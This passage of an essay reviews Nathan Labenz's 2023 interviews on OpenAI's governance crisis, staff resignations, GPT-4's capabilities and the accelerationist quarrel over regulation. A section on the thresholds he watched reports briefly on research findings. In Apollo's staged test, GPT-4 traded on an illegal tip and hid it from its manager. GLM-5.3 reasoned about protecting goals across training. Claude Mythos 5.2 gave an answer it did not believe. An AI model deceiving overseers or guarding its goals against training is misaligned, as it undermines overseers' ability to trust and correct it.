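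OpenAI did not take the advice. In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started". The nonprofit meant to restrain the company still controls it on paper, but has owned only 26% of it since the October 2025 reorganisation, and all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Musk had asked the court to dismantle the for-profit and remove Altman and Brockman, as Ruwitch (2026) reported, but the verdict left the structure unchanged.

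Labenz's opinion of OpenAI had fallen by mid-2024, when he said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast* that the company was "becoming a real cause for concern". He cited the departures and the agreements that kept former staff from criticising it. He had not given up on the leading developers as a group, though, and still found it much easier to imagine worse leaders than better ones.

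By early 2026, Labenz's praise was fainter. In The Cognitive Revolution episode *Success without Dignity*, he called the three frontier companies "at least reasonably responsible actors" and put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 10% and 90%. The episode's sponsors included Anthropic's model Claude and Google, which is a reason to discount the compliment slightly.

### Staff as the last check

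Labenz thought OpenAI's employees might restrain the company if neither the board nor the company's promises could. He and Wiblin were discussing a column by Ezra Klein of the New York Times, who had argued that the nonprofit board was supposed to be able to switch the company off. "But there is no off button", Klein wrote, because the business could rebuild itself elsewhere and its competitors would carry on. He concluded that governments should do the job.

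Sutskever testified in his deposition that executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that Toner answered, in substance, that this could be consistent with the mission. He also testified that the board talked briefly with Anthropic that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but the talks ended over practical obstacles. Nearly all the staff were ready to follow Altman to Microsoft, so closing OpenAI might have moved the work there rather than stopped it.

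Labenz drew a different lesson from the same revolt. The staff had beaten the board because they could all leave, and he thought they could use that power for caution too. If just 5% of them, or 35 of roughly 700 employees, gave up their jobs and shares to say that something was badly wrong, he thought the world would pay attention and a government might step in. Wiblin added that the off switch might have worked if the board had given its reasons, since nobody had shown the employees any evidence. But he worried that most employees would stay quiet and work on their own part of the model.

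Employees also had money at stake, as they were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $90 billion when the board dismissed Altman. Kahn reports that those who left had to sign an agreement that let OpenAI take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. In May 2024, after Vox had exposed the clause, Altman said that he was embarrassed, had not known about it and would have it changed. He also said that OpenAI had never enforced it, though the threat alone could keep people quiet.

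The protests of 2024 never reached the number Labenz had given. Besides Sutskever and Leike, at least six safety researchers left OpenAI within a few months. In June, thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking AI companies to let employees raise concerns without retaliation. Seven were former OpenAI employees, and four were current employees who signed anonymously.

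The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026) that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk then surged. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Labenz had doubted that one or two people would be heard, but Coxon alone was enough to get attention, so Labenz seems to have overestimated how many people it would take. Getting a company or a government to act on that attention is harder, and he never said how many resignations that would take.

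On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio went further and urged safety-minded staff to leave, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Labenz's check also depends on people being willing to leave, but each can resign only once, and the colleagues who stay may be less inclined to object. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever's absence from OpenAI after the crisis had already weakened the Superalignment team, because he was the only member with enough influence to get it more computing power.

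## What AI could do in late 2023, and the quarrel over how fast to build it

Labenz hoped OpenAI's staff would be ready to walk out over AGI, but he wanted existing AI to spread much faster. In the 80,000 Hours transcript of episode 176, he calls himself an "adoption accelerationist and a hyperscaling pauser", where hyperscaling means training ever larger models with ever more computing power. He would have given GPT-4 to anyone it could help, but put off building AI that was better than people at everything until its makers knew how to control it.

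### Why he wanted to spread GPT-4 and stop there

Labenz thought GPT-4 was in a sweet spot, useful for many jobs but too weak to be very dangerous. He estimated that it let him write software three times faster. He imagined a model reading case files for the city of Detroit, where he lives, to find people who qualified for benefits they weren't getting. He wouldn't have fully trusted its answers, but the staff had more files than they could handle, so even a rough first pass would help.

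Labenz did not want AI development to go much further because he thought capabilities were improving faster than controls. Given a chemical database and a remotely operated laboratory, GPT-4 could turn a typed request into a real sample of aspirin. OpenAI had made it hard to get a racist remark out of the model, but by his account it still went along with most requests whose harm was less obvious. Nobody has a common scale for capabilities and controls, so his comparison was an impression. His best evidence is the phishing request he repeated on each new version of GPT-4, though the last version did slightly better.

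Labenz worried much less about narrow systems. A self-driving car can kill someone, but "it's not going to start doing science one day by surprise". People can compare its record with human drivers' and decide whether to allow it.

Labenz preferred to release models early so that people could get used to weaker systems first. Building a model takes data, chips and an algorithm. The data and chips were piling up anyway, partly because of video, gaming and cryptocurrency, and he called this build-up a "compute overhang". The algorithm seemed to him the easy part. He guessed that a programmer could write the transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, in under 50 lines of code, and that researchers would soon find a substitute if somebody banned it. He therefore argued that a company can't stop others from building a strong model by hiding its own, and that hiding it widens the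 gap between what is possible and what the public has seen, until somebody closes it in one jump.

Wiblin had at first worried that releasing ChatGPT and GPT-4 would draw more money and competitors into the AI race. He changed his mind partly because the number of AI papers had been rising steeply for years, so researchers hadn't needed the releases to draw their attention to AI, but lawmakers had. The growth in papers is good evidence about researchers but weak evidence about investors, who were a large part of his original worry.

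The overhang argument also counts against the pause Labenz wanted. If the leading companies stop training larger models while chips and data keep accumulating, whoever starts again first can make a bigger jump. He doesn't address this directly. He comes closest when he says that governments can see the largest training projects, which use tens of thousands of chips at about $30,000 each and as much electricity as a small town. A government could therefore hold back everyone in its territory at once, but the overhang would still grow.

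### Cars, diagnoses and robot training

Labenz began his account of the OpenAI crisis by reading out two research results, on cars and medicine, to show accelerationists that he shared their enthusiasm.

*Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) compared insurance claims against Waymo's driverless taxis with claims against human drivers in the same postal areas. The taxis had no injury claims in 3.8 million miles, while human drivers had 1.11 per million miles. At the human rate, there would have been about four claims over that distance, and the chance of seeing none is between 1% and 2%. The taxis had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers. The human figures were solid because they came from over 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles, according to Waymo (2023). But the study's authors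 worked for Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, and 3.8 million miles is a short distance for measuring injuries.

The result has held up over longer distances. A second study with Swiss Re found two injury claims, both still open, in 25.3 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance, a difference Waymo (2024) described as a 92% reduction. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that Waymo had reported 200 million driverless miles by February 2026.

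Labenz was less careful about Waymo's competitors. He grouped Waymo with Tesla, although Tesla's cars needed a driver to supervise them. The Tesla he borrowed drove him for eight hours, mostly well, but handed back control in a thunderstorm. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about 20 feet. She survived, and Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. Labenz wrongly blamed an ambulance for the accident, and Wiblin wrongly spoke of a fatality.

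The medical study tested GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of a Vision-Language Model on Challenging Medical Cases*, gave it 934 cases from a quiz on the New England Journal of Medicine's website, each with a picture and five possible answers. It got 61% right, against 49% for people who had taken the quiz. Those people were probably doctors and trainees, but nobody checked, and some may have guessed. GPT-4V's advantage came from the text, since it did better than people when the caption was long but worse when the caption contained little information.

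The researchers also tested GPT-4V on 69 long, difficult case reports. It listed the correct diagnosis in 80% of them when given only the text, but in 58% when also given the images. In episode 177 Labenz said it had outperformed people on these cases, but the researchers had compared it with people only on the quiz.

Labenz wanted patients to have immediate access to GPT-4V for second opinions. He argued that people without a doctor have few other options, and that people with one can discuss the answer with their doctor. But patients usually have to judge a second opinion by its explanation, and *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (2024) reports flawed reasoning in 35.5% of the cases where GPT-4V chose the right answer. This is a reason to check the answer with a doctor, and it weakens the argument for giving GPT-4V to people who don't have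 one.

Labenz also said that Google's Med-PaLM 2 could take in images and genetic data, and that doctors preferred its answers to other doctors' on eight of nine measures. He was describing two systems as one. The eight-of-nine result is for Med-PaLM 2, which answered written questions. Med-PaLM M, which Google described separately in July 2023, handled images and genetic data.

His third example impressed him most. Robots can learn by trial and error, but they need a reward function, a formula that scores each attempt. If the formula rewards only complete success, a beginner never scores and so never learns, which is why experts write formulas that give partial credit. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave this job to GPT-4:

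1. GPT-4 read the simulator's code and a description of the task, then wrote 16 reward functions.
2. A simulated robot trained with each function, and the program measured how well it then did the task.
3. GPT-4 received the best function and a report on the training, and wrote 16 new versions.

The researchers repeated this for five rounds in each of five runs, producing 400 functions per task. They report that GPT-4 outperformed human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. That is 24 tasks, but in their detailed results, 24 is the number on which GPT-4 either beat or matched the experts. Labenz singled out a robotic hand twirling a pen, which was done only in simulation.

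Labenz had been telling people that GPT-4 had no eureka moments, and after this paper he changed that to "precious few". Wiblin called the result "insight-adjacent", which seems about right. GPT-4 wrote new and useful formulas, but people set the goal, and the model had hundreds of scored attempts at reaching it.

### The thresholds he was watching

Labenz wanted people to notice certain changes in AI as soon as they happened. One was a model deceiving its own user. He had not seen this as a tester, but he knew of a recent experiment in which Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had GPT-4 play a stock trader. The model acted on an illegal tip and hid this from its manager. Another change was the ability to carry out long tasks alone. The founder of the AI company Inflection had proposed testing whether an AI could make a million dollars online, and Labenz would have chosen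 a lower threshold.

He also watched for original discoveries, and AI made several in 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, May 2026). In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones (The Quantum Insider, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, November 2026).

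The evidence about goals is harder to interpret. Apollo Research found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would affect later models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, October 2026). It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Mowshowitz quotes a related case in *Fable and Mythos 5.2: The System Card* (November 2026). In one training episode, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 gave the answer it thought was expected instead of the one it believed.

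| Threshold | Late 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving users | GPT-4 did so in Apollo's staged test | Mythos 5.2 knowingly gave an answer it did not believe in one training episode |
| Original discoveries | Almost none from general models | Proofs of famous open problems |
| Goals of its own | No consistent sign | GLM-5.3 sometimes acts to protect goals, apparently its developers' |
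| Long autonomous tasks | Short tasks, with frequent failures | Software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more |

Teams of models can now manage much larger projects. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic describes how dozens of models working under one researcher wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Labenz had said that a system able to do science and pursue long-range goals was "a whole different kind of animal" from a self-driving car. By that standard, general models have moved past the sweet spot where he wanted to pause.

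He took comfort from one limit on AI's autonomy, saying that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had just agreed to keep it out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Newspapers had predicted such a pledge before the two presidents met in November 2023, but the presidents announced only talks about AI's risks. They did not affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons until they met in Peru in November 2024.

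### The quarrel

In November 2023 the investor Hemant Taneja announced that more than 35 venture capital firms and 15 other companies had signed a set of voluntary commitments on AI. By Labenz's account in the 80,000 Hours transcript of episode 177, they promised:

- responsible AI, including internal governance
- appropriate transparency and documentation
- forecasts of risks and benefits
- auditing and testing
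- continued improvement through feedback

Each signatory could decide what "appropriate" meant. Taneja also warned that bad regulation might slow innovation and make America uncompetitive.

Many accelerationists were furious, including people at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm Marc Andreessen co-founded. Some vowed never to sign such promises and told founders to avoid the firms that had. Others posted emails cancelling meetings with those firms. Labenz was baffled, because an industry that wants to avoid regulation could point to the promises as proof that it can manage itself. He compared the response to a self-driving car company telling the public, after a fatal crash, that some people were going to die and everyone should put up with it.

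He passed over an argument that the objectors to Taneja's list had. Start-ups need investors' money, so a promise made by investors can become a condition of funding. Voluntary rules can also lead to compulsory ones. The White House obtained promises from leading AI companies in July 2023, and Biden's executive order on AI followed in October. Andreessen had already warned in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that big companies would use safety rules to shut out competitors. These concerns explain why people opposed the list, but hardly explain why they were so hostile.

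Andreessen made the wider case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October. He argued that technology is the main lasting source of growth, and that its inventors keep only about 2% of the value it creates. He expected AI to speed up progress in everything else, including medicine, and so concluded that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. In the earlier essay, he had called the fear that AI might decide to kill people a category error, because a machine is not alive and wants nothing. Two founders of the accelerationist movement had gone further in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), writing under pseudonyms that they had no particular allegiance to biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

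Labenz agreed with 80% or even 90% of Andreessen's manifesto. He argues for driverless cars and AI medical advice much as Andreessen does, since both count the people harmed by delay. They disagree about systems that might pursue goals. If a machine can't want anything, there is less reason to treat a general model differently from a car. Apollo's work on GLM-5.3 weakens that argument, because a model that acts to protect a goal can cause trouble whether or not it wants anything in the human sense.

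Labenz's main complaint was that Andreessen had published a list of enemies. He remembered it as a list of people, but Andreessen wrote that the enemies were "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". The ideas included existential risk, tech ethics, and trust and safety. Many people work in these fields for a living, so it isn't surprising that they took the list personally.

Labenz also criticised people who shared his worries, especially those who called Altman a mass murderer. Their opponents had by then accused them of something like murder too. Labenz thought the best defence of such language came from the writer Erik Hoel, who argued that shocking statements get people's attention and widen the range of acceptable opinion. Wiblin doubted that this worked on Twitter, where most posts reach only people who already follow the argument.

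Both men thought the discussion had become much worse within a few months. Labenz tentatively suggested that people had fallen back on their usual political loyalties once Congress held hearings and the White House acted. Wiblin put more blame on Twitter, which rewards posts that humiliate an opponent and drives away people who dislike shouting. But in January 2023 Labenz had described the AI discussion there as researchers and enthusiasts cheering each other on. Twitter already had likes and retweets then, so its design can't by itself explain the change. Politics better explains why the discussion got worse when it did, though Twitter explains more of the tone.

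### Did opposing regulation so loudly backfire?

Labenz expected opponents of regulation to bring it on by being so belligerent. He thought that if a leading investor rejected even voluntary promises, the government would conclude that it could not trust the industry. Wiblin was more worried that a disaster, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or cyberattack, would provoke an excessive crackdown. He advised opponents of regulation to propose the smallest rule that could prevent such a disaster.

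At least through 2025, the forecast proved wrong in Washington, where the loudest opponents of regulation gained influence. Andreessen endorsed Donald Trump in 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The accelerationists did less well in Congress and the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Both laws apply to models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Biden's order had used the same threshold for reporting, and Labenz had found it reasonable because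 he expected only about ten companies to reach it. So the state laws are closer to the narrow rules that he and Wiblin recommended than to a crackdown. It is also hard to attribute the laws to the accelerationists' manners, since many state lawmakers had their own reasons for wanting them.

The industry has also turned to election spending. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

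There is better evidence for Labenz's guess that a clear majority of the public was uneasy about AI and open to regulation. In the summer of 2023, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC reported that most American adults hold that view. But voters can hold it without basing their vote on it, so well-funded opponents of regulation can still have influence.

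The heads of leading AI companies now propose limits. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limits only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). This is close to what Labenz asked for in 2023, although Anthropic's delay is short and its smaller-scale research continues.
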